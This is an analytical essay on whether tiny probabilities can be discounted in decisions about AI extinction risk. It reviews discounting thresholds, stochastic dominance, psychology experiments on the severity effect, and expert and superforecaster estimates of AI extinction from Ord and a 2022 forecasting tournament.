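In the eighteenth century, Buffon and Condorcet used mortality figures to set thresholds below which a probability could be ignored. A forum *Summary* of Kosonen's work on tiny probabilities and the far future explains that 1 in 10,000 was the chance of a 56-year-old dying on a given day, which most people of that age ignore. But this is evidence about what people are used to, and a 56-year-old who ignores the risk today may still make a will. Monton regards the choice of threshold as "subjective within reason". On this view, two reasonable people could agree that an action has a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction, and one could be right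 to ignore that chance while the other was right to act on it.

### Objections to a threshold

Even if everyone agreed on a threshold, it would be odd for the principles of good decision-making to change there. Rethink Priorities imagines someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million and has to choose between two free missile launchers for use against an approaching asteroid. One has a 1 in 1 billion chance of success and the other 1 in 2 billion. She should obviously take the first, but because she treats both chances as zero, she has no reason to prefer it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes the same objection about risks, since someone who ignores tiny probabilities would be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. The person choosing a launcher could use the ignored probabilities only to break ties, but then it is hard to explain why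 a 1 in 1 billion chance matters when she chooses between launchers but not when she chooses between a launcher and nothing.

The result also depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls the simplest rule naive discounting. It drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold. A forum's reference entry on *Pascal's Mugging* notes that an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. A 5 per cent chance of AI extinction could be split among a million detailed scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 20 million. Naive discounting with Borel's threshold would then drop all of them, and the person would act as if AI posed no risk of extinction.

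Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, called tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores an outcome only if the probability of something at least as bad, or of something at least as good, is below the threshold. Splitting extinction into a million scenarios then makes no difference, because the scenarios are all at the bad end and together still have a probability of 5 per cent. But tail discounting still leads to timidity, and Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of discounting either gives some fanatical verdicts or makes people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

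The most practically important objection is that small chances add up. Rethink Priorities takes an example from Chappell in which a billion people could each build a missile, at moderate cost, with an independent one in a billion chance of deflecting a killer asteroid. Anyone who ignores chances below 1 in 100 million would not build one. If all of them did, the chance that at least one missile would deflect the asteroid would be about 63 per cent.

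The same can happen to one person over a lifetime. Gregory Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. That is below Buffon's threshold, so someone who applied it to one crossing at a time would never look. At one crossing a day for 50 years, her chance of serious injury would be roughly one in seven. She could sensibly apply the threshold to the habit of not looking instead of to each crossing, but then she needs a rule for which actions to group together, and her choice of rule will often determine whether she may ignore the risk.

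Rethink Priorities thinks discounting is easier to defend when the small probability comes from ignorance. The missile builders know how likely each missile is to hit, whereas someone facing Pascal's mugger is only expressing doubt about what the world is like. Her evidence may be too coarse for her to tell a chance of 10^-12 from one of 10^-15, and Rethink Priorities argues that she is then sometimes justified in treating the chance as zero. This gives a less arbitrary threshold, at the point where she can no longer tell probabilities apart. But zero is an odd choice for someone who can't tell 10^-12 from 10^-15, because if 10^24 lives were at stake, either probability would be high enough to justify acting.

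Rejecting discounting also leads to problems, because fanatics behave strangely too. Suppose a fanatic owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game that pays in happy lives, with one extra life added to every prize. Whatever she wins will be finite, and she values a fresh ticket for the ordinary game above any finite prize. She therefore knows that after seeing her result, she would pay $100 to swap it for a fresh ticket. That would leave her with an ordinary ticket and $100 less, which is worse than what she has now. So she pays $50 in advance to prevent the swap and keep the ticket she already owns. Kosonen gives a version of this case and concludes that the debate over fanaticism is unresolved.

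### Stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney looks for a way to decline the mugger's offer without choosing a threshold. He suggests that rationality may require only a very modest rule, which is to avoid stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. For example, a 60 per cent chance of saving two lives and a 40 per cent chance of saving one dominates a fifty-fifty chance of saving two or one.

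This seems to permit almost anything when the options are considered in isolation. For example, neither saving 1,000 people for certain nor taking a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 2 million dominates the other, because the first is more likely to save at least one person and the second is more likely to save more than 1,000. But Tarsney points out that someone who cares about the total value in the world is also very unsure how much value it already contains. Adding this uncertainty to both options can make the gamble dominate.

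To see how, suppose the sure option saves a lives and the gamble saves M lives, a larger number, with probability p. Suppose also that her uncertainty about the rest of the world follows a curve that falls away exponentially on both sides of its peak, with a scale of s lives. The gamble then dominates whenever

p × (1 − e^(−M/s)) ≥ 1 − e^(−a/s).

If s is a billion lives and a is 1,000, the right-hand side is about 1 in a million. The 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 2 million lives makes the left-hand side about 2 in a million, so she has to take that gamble. But the left-hand side is always less than p, because the bracket is always less than 1. She may therefore decline any gamble with a probability below about 1 in a million, no matter how many lives it might save.

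This threshold depends on the size of the sure gain and on how uncertain she is about everything else, so it isn't a matter of taste. But if s is 10^20 lives, the threshold falls to 1 in 10^17, and she has to accept many gambles that Monton would ignore. Kosonen notes that stochastic dominance can still require a fanatical choice. Her decision would also depend on how much value there might be in distant galaxies, much like the oddity that Beckstead and Thomas find in timidity.

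### Extinction and the chance of preventing it

Hardly anyone in the dispute over AI puts the probability of extinction itself below these thresholds. Thorstad's figure for existential catastrophe from all causes by 2100, about 1 in 600, is well above even Buffon's threshold. Grilo's guess of 1 in 10 million for extinction in the next ten years is below Borel's threshold but 200 million times Monton's.

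Lewis argues that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or more as a Pascal's mugging, because people routinely take great care over such risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the chance that this causes a fatal crash on any given flight is less than one in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before take-off, and passengers are glad that they do. Lewis's limit is cautious, and he accepts that a probability of 10^-60 may need different treatment. He also thinks people who put an AI risk at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 are wrong to say that working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager.

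A forum post from April 2026 rejects the argument that extinction is too likely for AI safety work to be a Pascal's mugging. In its example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You object that this is a Pascal's mugging, and he answers that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50 per cent. You should obviously keep your wallet, because giving it to him is extremely unlikely to change the outcome. The post argues that whether the offer is a mugging depends only on the probability that your wallet makes a difference, not on the probability of hell.

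That is correct, and it means that a 10 per cent chance of AI extinction doesn't settle whether anyone should work on preventing it. The post then says that an individual's chance of making the difference is high enough, since each of us is at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, because billions of people must be about that close to a president and hardly any of them influence what presidents do. A commenter added that safety work can also backfire, so the chance of causing a catastrophe has to be subtracted from the chance of averting one.

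Greaves and MacAskill's own defence doesn't have this fault, because it concerns the probability of success. They estimate that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent and that $1 billion would remove 1 per cent of that risk, which gives the money a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. They offer this figure as a lower bound. They also note that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one in a million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical for a cyclist to wear a helmet.

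### One society and one donor

If a donor's effect is proportional to her money, a donor with $10,000 has a hundred-thousandth of the effect of a government with $1 billion. (In their paper's passage on individual donors, Greaves and MacAskill write $10 billion, but their result, 1 in 10 billion, fits $1 billion.) The table keeps the assumption that $1 billion averts 1 per cent of catastrophes.

| Probability of an AI catastrophe | Chance that $1 billion averts it | Chance that $10,000 averts it |
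|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

Under Monton's threshold, nobody in the table may ignore the chance of success. Under Borel's, the government must consider it in the first two rows, but the donor may always ignore it, because her $10,000 would have only a 1 in 10 million chance of averting an AI catastrophe even if one were otherwise certain. Exaggerating the probability of extinction would therefore not help convince a follower of Borel that her donation was justified.

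Greaves and MacAskill admit that the case is less clear for individuals and that few everyday decisions depend on a chance as small as 1 in 10 billion. The chance of casting the deciding vote in an election is higher than that. Lewis cites estimates that put it between 1/N and 10/N in an election with N voters, which is at least 1 in 100 million when 100 million people vote. Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to trust their intuitions about what society should do and to distrust intuitions about very low probabilities.

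The donor could also argue that 100,000 people like her would make up the whole $1 billion, so if they all ignore their own small chances, they repeat the missile builders' mistake. The strength of this argument depends on why each chance is small. Each missile hits or misses independently, so more missiles mean a better chance of a hit. The mugger either has magic powers or he doesn't, and a million people giving him their wallets wouldn't change the chance that he has those powers. AI safety research is probably somewhere in between. More researchers can try more approaches, but if there is only a one in a billion chance that any research could help, no number of donors can raise the chance of success above that.

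Discounting rules also differ in which probabilities they apply to. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and the donation lowers it by 1 in 100 million, extinction and survival are both likely enough, whether or not she gives, that neither naive discounting nor tail discounting removes them. The small difference the donation makes then counts in full. To ignore the donation, she needs a rule that ignores small differences in probability. That rule is stronger than one that ignores improbable outcomes, and it is the one that fails in the case of the missiles.

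The ordinary rules can instead remove the largest futures from the calculation. Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of 10^18 future lives could come from a one in a billion credence that humanity fills the Solar System with 10^27 people. Someone who used Borel's threshold would ignore that possibility. If she was left with 10^14 lives on Earth, $1 billion spent on AI safety would still save a billion lives in expectation, against 250,000 for bednets. If she counted only the eight billion people now alive, the same spending on AI safety would save 80,000, fewer than bednets would. According to the forum summary, Kosonen thinks the case for longtermism still holds when small probabilities are discounted.

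Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, is less confident. He compares giving $1 million to very poor people, which he values at about 3,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to reduce existential risk. He assumes that our influence on the world fades with time. Reducing existential risk is usually the better choice for someone willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But on some plausible assumptions, it is better mostly because of those probabilities, so someone who ignores them could reasonably prefer to give the money to the poor.

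Thorstad argues that the probabilities longtermists rely on can fall below even Monton's threshold. He says the figure of 1 in 100,000 may be reasonable if the only uncertainty is ordinary factual uncertainty. But the best longtermist scenarios also need several radical claims about the future, such as the time of perils hypothesis, and contested philosophical claims about how to make decisions. If each of these had a 10 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, eleven of them would bring the government's chance below 5 × 10^-16, and six would bring the donor's below it.

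The arithmetic correctly gives the probability of securing an astronomically valuable future. But most of those claims don't lower the chance of preventing AI from killing the eight billion people now alive, which doesn't require existential risk to stay low for a million years afterwards. It is also unclear whether doubts about philosophy should be multiplied in like doubts about facts. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people handle uncertainty between theories of value by maximising expected utility, giving any credence to a fanatical theory will make them behave like fanatics. On that approach, philosophical doubt would make tiny probabilities more important.

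### What a threshold does to the number people give

If people may ignore small chances in decisions, they don't need to lower a credence to avoid a decision they dislike. A civil servant could believe that AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction and that her department's budget would reduce this by one in a billion. Using Borel's threshold, she could report the 2 per cent honestly and spend the money on hospitals. A critic who finds fanaticism absurd can accept a longtermist's probability of extinction, whether it is 5 per cent or one in a trillion, and object only to acting on a minute chance of preventing it. Much of the pressure to dispute the probability comes from assuming that anyone who accepts it must also accept what expected value recommends.

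Like Yudkowsky's rule about small chances, however, a threshold can tempt people to exaggerate probabilities. Buffon's standard ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, so a $1 billion programme that would avert 1 per cent of AI catastrophes is worth considering only if the probability of a catastrophe is at least 1 per cent. An advocate who believes the probability is 0.5 per cent would have to claim twice that for the programme to be considered.

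## Experiments on whether severe outcomes are judged more likely

People may inflate a probability without noticing, even if they have no motive to exaggerate, and advocates who do have a motive may still report an honest number. Psychologists have tested whether people judge an outcome more likely when it is worse, a tendency known as the severity effect. Real dangers are poor test cases because terrible events are usually rarer than mild ones, which justifies lower estimates, but also get more news coverage, which can push estimates up. To isolate the effect of severity, an experimenter has to give everyone the same evidence about probability and change only how bad the outcome would be.

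### The orchard

*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested whether people judge an outcome more likely when it is more severe. Online participants saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree, with yellow cells for trees that bore bad fruit. One group read that the bad apples were sour. The other read that pesticide had made them fatally poisonous, and that the farmer's young daughter kept picking fruit there despite his warnings. Everyone estimated the chance of picking a bad apple at random, for one grid with under 5 per cent yellow cells, one with half and one with more than 90 per cent. Counting the cells would have taken too long, but the correct answer for each grid was the same for both groups.

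The group with the poisonous apples gave higher estimates on all three grids. Harris (2009) describes this and similar studies in his doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in people's answers each comparison explains, excluding variation due to other factors in the design.

| Study | What differed between the groups | People analysed | Variation explained |
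|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisonous or sour apples | 73 | 9% |
| 2 | The same | 100 | 4% |
| 3 | The same, with new colours and proportions | 227 | 2% |
| 4 | Bomb might hit a city or empty fields | 61 | 0.1% |
| 5 | The same, with a grid over the map | 110 | 0.4% |
| 6 | Farmer can or can't still protect his daughter | 192 | 3% |
| 7 | Falling debris might hit a town or wasteland | 205 | 2% |
| 8 | Chance of winning a luxury watch or a paperweight | 99 | 0.3% |
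| 9 | Chance of finding a cure for cancer or cold sores | 88 | 1.2%, in the wrong direction |
| 10 | The same | 100 | 0.0% |

Severity had only a small effect on estimates in the orchard studies. Harris's test statistics imply that the two groups' estimates differed by about 5 percentage points in the first study and about 3 in the next two. People made a larger error unrelated to severity, which was to overestimate the chance in general. When under 5 per cent of the trees were bad, those who thought the apples were merely sour put the chance at 13 per cent on average.

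### Whether anyone can still act

In studies 4 and 5, a plane short of fuel has to drop its bomb, which will either fall safely into a river or explode on the surrounding land. Participants judged an explosion about equally likely whether the land was a crowded city or empty fields. Harris suspected this was because nobody in the story could do anything more, whereas the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard.

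To test this, he made the apples poisonous for everyone in study 6. One group read that the farmer had no feasible steps left. The other read that the farmer was considering an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting his daughter, and wanted an estimate to help him decide. The second group's estimates were about 3 points higher on average, although the gap disappeared when nearly all the trees were bad.

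Study 7 varied both severity and whether the Royal Air Force had a choice of site. The RAF wanted to train pilots over either a town, where falling debris would kill people, or a wasteland, where it would only leave litter. Some participants read that the RAF was still choosing a site, and others that it had no alternative. Harris reports that severity raised estimates only when the RAF had a choice, but the severity effects in the two conditions did not differ significantly from each other. The bomber studies are also weaker evidence than they seem, because with 61 and 110 people they could easily have missed a gap of 3 points.

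Making a good outcome better had no such effect. People thought an employee was no more likely to draw a box containing a £9,820 watch than one containing a £9.99 paperweight. They also thought scientists were no more likely to find rainforest plants that could cure cancer than plants that could cure cold sores. Harris ran another test in which participants themselves could win a chocolate bar, and again found no effect. If this holds more generally, imagining a wonderful future for humanity shouldn't by itself make people think it more probable, so the charge against longtermists depends on their dread of losing that future.

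### The cost of guessing too low

Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, offers an explanation that doesn't treat the severity effect as a simple error. She argues that when people are unsure of a quantity, they consider the consequences of misjudging it, which are often worse in one direction than the other. Someone who underestimates her risk of skin cancer may skip check-ups that would have saved her life, while overestimating it leads to a few unnecessary appointments and then relief at the good news.

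The same thing happens with prices. Weber imagines that your mechanic values an old Volvo at $2,300 and your uncle, who knows less about cars, at $1,800. Giving the mechanic's opinion 70 per cent of the weight produces an estimate of $2,150. A buyer, afraid of paying too much, might settle on $2,025 as the true value, while a seller with the same information might settle on $2,275.

If the cost of a mistake is proportional to its size, a simple rule gives the cheapest number to report. Let c_u be the cost of each percentage point by which the report is too low, and c_o the cost of each point by which it is too high. Raising the report slightly saves money if the right figure is above it and wastes money if the right figure is below it. The two balance when

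P(right figure is below the report) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

In the earlier example, a person's median estimate for AI extinction is 0.1 per cent, with a spread of one order of magnitude. If she thinks underestimating is nine times as bad as overestimating, the formula gives 9/10, so she should report the number that she thinks has a 90 per cent chance of being above the right figure, which is about 1.9 per cent.

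| Cost of underestimating, compared with overestimating | Chance that the right figure is lower than the report | Report |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 10% | 0.005% |
| Equal | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 times | 75% | 0.5% |
| 9 times | 90% | 1.9% |
| 99 times | 99% | 21% |

Averaging over her uncertainty already gives 1.2 per cent, so the unequal harms of a missed warning and a false alarm explain less of the 1.9 per cent than they seem to. Unequal harms can also lower a reported probability. Someone who thinks a false alarm about AI would be nine times as bad as a missed warning, because it would delay cures for many diseases, should report 1 in 19,000 on the same evidence.

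The rule applies only when the probability is uncertain. Someone who knew that it was exactly 0.1 per cent would have no reason to report anything else, however much worse one error would be than the other. The rule also requires someone to use the estimate, since a mistaken estimate that affects no decision does no harm. Harris uses this to explain why control mattered in his experiments. Weber expects people to overestimate the probability of good outcomes too, because optimism can help to bring them about, but Harris disagrees because he sees no comparable harm in underestimating the chance of a prize.

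Weber's main evidence comes from experiments she ran with Denis Hilton on how people interpret verbal probabilities. People usually took "slight chance" to mean a higher probability for stomach trouble than for skin cancer, because stomach trouble is much more common. But people who considered themselves equally prone to both gave the higher number to skin cancer. Harris notes that this effect of severity was reliable only in scenarios borrowed from an earlier study, where the most severe case involved deciding whether to have a flu jab that might have life-threatening side effects. It was not reliable when a doctor at a routine check-up told patients what might happen to them. This fits his view that severity raises estimates only when a decision depends on them, although he noticed the difference between the scenarios only after the results were in.

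### Belief or report

The severity effect could change people's credences or only the probabilities they report. Harris thinks the evidence favours a change in credence, though he calls the question difficult to settle. His strongest example is a negotiation experiment by William Bottom and Paul Paese, in which pairs of people bargained over a used truck while each privately wrote down an estimate of the other side's limit. These estimates were biased in the writer's favour, and they couldn't have been bluffs, because the opponent never saw them. When the two sides revealed their true limits, some people decided their opponents were lying. But the experiment was about prices rather than severe outcomes, and the bias it found was wishful thinking. The orchard studies didn't ask participants for a second estimate in private or with a reward for accuracy, which would have been a more direct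 test.

### Weather forecasters and doctors

Harris mentions studies of professionals who estimate risks. Weather forecasters in some experiments overestimated the probability of severe weather, and radiographers in one study overestimated the chance that a growth was a malignant tumour. Severity could explain both findings, but so could rarity. Severe storms and malignant tumours are rare, and people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events whether or not they are bad, as they did with the sour apples.

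Forecasters may have a reason to overstate even a small chance of ordinary rain, since a listener who gets soaked will be angrier than one who carries an umbrella for nothing. Harris supposes that getting wet is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella, so taking one is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. If the real chance is 5 per cent and a considerate forecaster announces 15, the listener takes an umbrella that isn't worth carrying, because both of them have allowed for how unpleasant it is to get wet.

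More recent evidence comes from weather agencies in Southeast Asia, which have been developing warnings based on a grid with four levels of likelihood and four of severity. In two studies with 363 weather professionals and trainees, psychologists described a possible effect of heavy rain, gave its probability as a range such as 60 to 80 per cent, and asked participants which square they would mark. Participants who judged an effect more severe tended to put it in a higher likelihood category too, even though they could express severity on its own scale.

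The results varied by country when the psychologists compared effects they had themselves classed as severe or minor. In the first study, with 150 people, severity raised the likelihood category in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In the second, with 213 people, severity raised it in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in the Philippines or Malaysia. The email inviting people in the Philippines to the second study had mistakenly revealed its research questions. The share of participants who gave severe effects higher likelihoods overall ranged from 47 per cent in the Philippines to 79 per cent in Vietnam.

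These professionals were given the probabilities, so their choice of category shows how they communicate a risk, not how they estimate one. The second study also asked them to convert finished warnings into percentages, and they gave higher percentages for severe effects than for minor ones in the same likelihood category. The danger can therefore be exaggerated twice, once by the person who issues a warning and again by the person who reads it. Most participants seemed unaware of doing this. When asked to choose between two ways of filling in the grid, only 17 to 32 per cent in each country preferred the one that raised likelihood along with severity, and their stated habits did not correlate with what they had done.

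Early warnings also influenced later judgments. Forecasters in Indonesia and Vietnam chose a higher likelihood the day before an event if they had warned of severe effects three days ahead, even though the expected effects had since become less severe. Something similar could happen to a person who first hears about AI as a threat to all human life and later learns that a smaller disaster is more plausible.

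### Replications and failures

*Unrealistic comparative optimism*, a later series of experiments on whether people underestimate dangers to themselves, also found a severity effect. In one experiment, 389 Americans estimated the chance that a container dropped from the air would land on a watercourse. Its contents would either poison a city's drinking water and kill thousands of people, or slightly change the taste. They also estimated the chance of rolling at least two sixes in four throws of a die, with or without $100 at stake. Estimates were higher when the outcome was bad, and severity explained about 2.5 per cent of the variation. Neither story mentions a decision that could change the outcome, so Harris's explanation does not easily account for the result.

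In the next experiment, which used real money, researchers described a game to 200 people at University College London. A player draws a counter four times from a bag of six, one of which is red, and puts it back after each draw. When drawing the red counter meant losing £5, people put the chance of drawing it at least once at 45.7 per cent on average, compared with 37.2 per cent when nothing was at stake. The correct answer is about 52 per cent, so the people with something to lose were closer to the truth. A severity effect shows that stakes influence a judgement, but that influence can make the judgement more accurate.

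The researchers repeated this experiment with 240 people and a more convincing procedure, in which participants found the £5 in an envelope and signed a form saying it was theirs. This time, overall estimates were no higher when money was at stake. They had no explanation for the difference between the two experiments and thought it might be due to chance.

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed a more general effect of stakes. He argued that people who care about an outcome become agitated and mistake that feeling for a sign that the outcome is likely. This could explain both optimism and pessimism. It would also support the critics of longtermism, because high stakes alone would raise people's probability estimates. But de Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce the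 results, and their combined analysis favoured the conclusion that there is no such effect.

### Fear without a higher estimate, and neglect

People can overreact to a dreadful possibility without overestimating its probability. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes an experiment in which participants said what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1 per cent chance of a shock and $10 for a 99 per cent chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty, participants would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99 per cent chance as a 1 per cent chance. Everyone knew the probabilities, but they had little effect on what people would pay to avoid the shock.

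Zeckhauser and Sunstein found something similar when they asked law students what they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water.

| Risk of cancer | Average payment, plain description | Average payment, gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in a million | $59 | $211 |

Each figure comes from only 13 to 20 students, so the exact amounts mean little. But an observer who saw the payments and not the probabilities could easily conclude that the gruesome description had made students overestimate the smaller risk. Critics could make the same mistake by inferring a high p(doom) from a longtermist's large donation.

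Zeckhauser and Sunstein also report that discussing an improbable danger makes people more worried about it, even if most of what they hear is trustworthy reassurance. In another study they cite, people felt more threatened by nuclear waste than by naturally occurring radon when the statistical risk was the same, apparently because someone was to blame for the waste. Unlike an asteroid, AI is made by companies that are to blame for it. That would make people more alarmed about AI whether or not they cared about the distant future.

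When people rely on their own experience instead of a stated probability, they tend to give rare dangers such as earthquakes too little weight, and often fail to prepare for them. Suppose a river has a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year. After 30 years beside it, about three quarters of residents will never have seen a flood, and many of them will act as though floods don't happen there. Nobody can have lived through human extinction, so a person who judges by experience will put its probability near zero, however dangerous AI is. Longtermists who deliberately imagine the disaster in detail may be correcting this mistake, or they may be overestimating the risk instead.

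### From apples to AI

A government that asks an expert to estimate AI risk before deciding on a treaty is in much the same position as the farmer who asks for an estimate before putting up a fence. In both cases the possible loss is terrible, someone can still prevent it, and the person giving the estimate knows what it is for. If Weber is right, estimates rise under these conditions. The effect could be stronger for AI than for apples, because the expert is much less certain. Someone looking at a grid of coloured cells might be wrong by ten percentage points, but informed estimates of the probability of AI extinction differ by orders of magnitude.

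The experiments give little indication of how much severity would raise a tiny probability. The orchard studies offered answers only in steps of 5 per cent, so participants could not answer 1 per cent, let alone one in a million. Severity added roughly the same number of percentage points whether few or many trees were bad. If it also added 3 percentage points to a probability of one in a million, the result would be slightly over 3 per cent, which is what the critics suspect has happened with AI. But severity might instead multiply the odds. In the £5 game, the rise from 37.2 to 45.7 per cent multiplied them by about 1.4, and the same factor would turn one in a million into 1.4 in a million. Both descriptions fit the data reasonably well at ordinary probabilities, but their results for one in a million differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

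The participants were also mostly students and people recruited online, who had no forecasting experience and usually no reason to be accurate. Someone who has spent years studying AI may be less swayed by a frightening story. Many of the weather professionals still linked likelihood to severity despite their relevant training, but they were converting between percentages and warning categories and did not have to estimate a risk from evidence.

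Even a strong severity effect might not raise longtermists' probability estimates more than anyone else's. The worst outcome in these experiments was the death of everyone in a city. Extinction would kill eight billion people, which is terrible even to someone who never thinks about later generations. If the effect levels off by eight billion deaths, adding 10^24 future people will not raise the estimate further. Future people are also much harder to picture than a farmer's daughter with a poisoned apple, so they may add very little if the effect depends on vivid fear.

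Longtermists clearly don't choose their estimates by minimising expected loss with the full value of the future on one side. For the person whose median is 0.1 per cent, the report with the lowest expected loss reaches 100 per cent once underestimating is about 740 times as bad as overestimating, and a ratio based on 10^24 lives could be far higher. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate of future lives, yet they put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent or more. The stakes could still have a weaker influence on longtermists' estimates.

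None of the experiments described here varied the size of the lost future. A researcher could do so by giving two groups the same evidence about AI but different accounts of humanity's future. One group would read that humanity will survive for a billion years if AI does not destroy it, and the other that an unavoidable cosmic event will end humanity in two centuries. Both groups would estimate the probability that AI kills all humans within the next few decades. The participants would have to care about future generations, because for anyone else the two versions describe nearly the same loss.

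## What longtermists and others report about AI extinction

If high stakes lead longtermists to overestimate the probability of AI extinction, we would expect them to give higher estimates than people who know as much about AI but care less about the distant future. We would expect many of their estimates to be a low round figure such as 1 per cent, because someone who thinks a risk is tiny but refuses to round it down to zero would pick a number like that. We would also expect them to overestimate every other threat to human survival, since an asteroid that killed everyone would destroy the same future as an AI that did.

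Someone who worries about AI because of arguments about AI would show a different pattern of estimates. They might give a high probability of extinction from AI, but they would have no reason to rate the risk from asteroids higher than astronomers do. Their estimate for AI would also change with news about AI, even if the size of the future stayed the same.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known list of such estimates by a longtermist. Ord gave AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He gave an asteroid or comet about 1 in a million, and an exploding star 1 in a billion. He was therefore willing to report probabilities far below 1 per cent, even with the whole future at stake.

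Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, compared Ord's figures with the median forecasts of the participating superforecasters. The table's last column shows his figure divided by theirs.

| Danger | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 |
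| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 6 |
| Other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 2 |
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 17 |

Ord's figures ought to be somewhat higher than the superforecasters', because he estimated existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, and allowed 20 more years for it. But if the stakes had inflated all his estimates, they should exceed the superforecasters' by a similar factor for every danger, and the factor is 1.4 for nuclear war and 330 for engineered pandemics.

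A critic could reply that stakes inflate an estimate only when the evidence leaves room for it. Astronomers have counted asteroids, so Ord had little freedom there, and his highest figures are for AI and engineered pandemics, where the evidence is thinnest. Ord's estimate for nuclear war counts against this reply. There is no record of nuclear wars from which to calculate how often they kill everyone, so he could easily have chosen a high number, but he chose 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. The nuclear experts in the tournament gave a median more than five times as high, 0.55 per cent, for extinction alone.

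This is good evidence that one prominent longtermist doesn't inflate every extinction risk. It can't show that his 1 in 10 estimate for AI is right, and he made that estimate before ChatGPT was released.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other dangers. Participants began with private forecasts, then spent months in teams, reading one another's reasoning, debating it and revising their forecasts. The institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations and bonuses for accurate short-range forecasts. Outcomes as distant as 2100 would be known too late to base payments on them, so for those questions it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would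 say.

The tournament counted AI as causing extinction if it reduced the world's population to below 5,000, and as causing a catastrophe if it killed more than 10 per cent of people within five years. Hadshar reports these medians.

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
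| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The median AI expert gave a probability of 3 per cent for extinction by 2100 but only 1 in 5,000 for extinction by 2030, so at least some experts can report less than 1 per cent for the death of everyone. They may do so only when the deadline makes them feel safe. In 2022, many participants would have thought that no AI built by 2030 could kill everyone, but would have been less sure about 2100.

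Apart from two much lower answers, the experts' individual answers for 2100 were spread fairly evenly between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. If experts had a floor, their answers should have clustered just above it. For 2030, the same experts' answers covered about ten orders of magnitude. Of the 163 experts and superforecasters who answered for 2100, seven gave exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. Without those seven, the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from about 1 in a million to 37 per cent. With so much disagreement, a median of 3 or 0.38 per cent is a poor guide to what any particular participant believed.

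### Effective altruists among the experts

On the face of it, the gap between the experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent supports the critics, because the experts had closer ties to effective altruism. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) quotes the full report as saying that about 42 per cent of experts and 9 per cent of superforecasters had attended an effective altruist meetup.

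That difference could explain the whole gap. If the same share applied to AI experts, about 12 of the 29 would have been to a meetup. Suppose all 12 gave more than 3 per cent. The median could still be 3 per cent if 14 of the other 17 gave less, and the forecasts of those 17 could have been just like the superforecasters'. But the figures are equally consistent with experts who had attended a meetup giving the same answers as those who hadn't. One would have to compare the two groups' forecasts to find out.

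Even that comparison wouldn't isolate longtermism, because people also go to effective altruist meetups to talk about malaria and factory farming. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the effective altruists surveyed as lukewarm about longtermism.

Recruitment may also have biased both groups. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, calls the experts a convenience sample. He thinks the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. So the experts in the tournament may have been less worried than experts in general, and the superforecasters more worried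 than other superforecasters.

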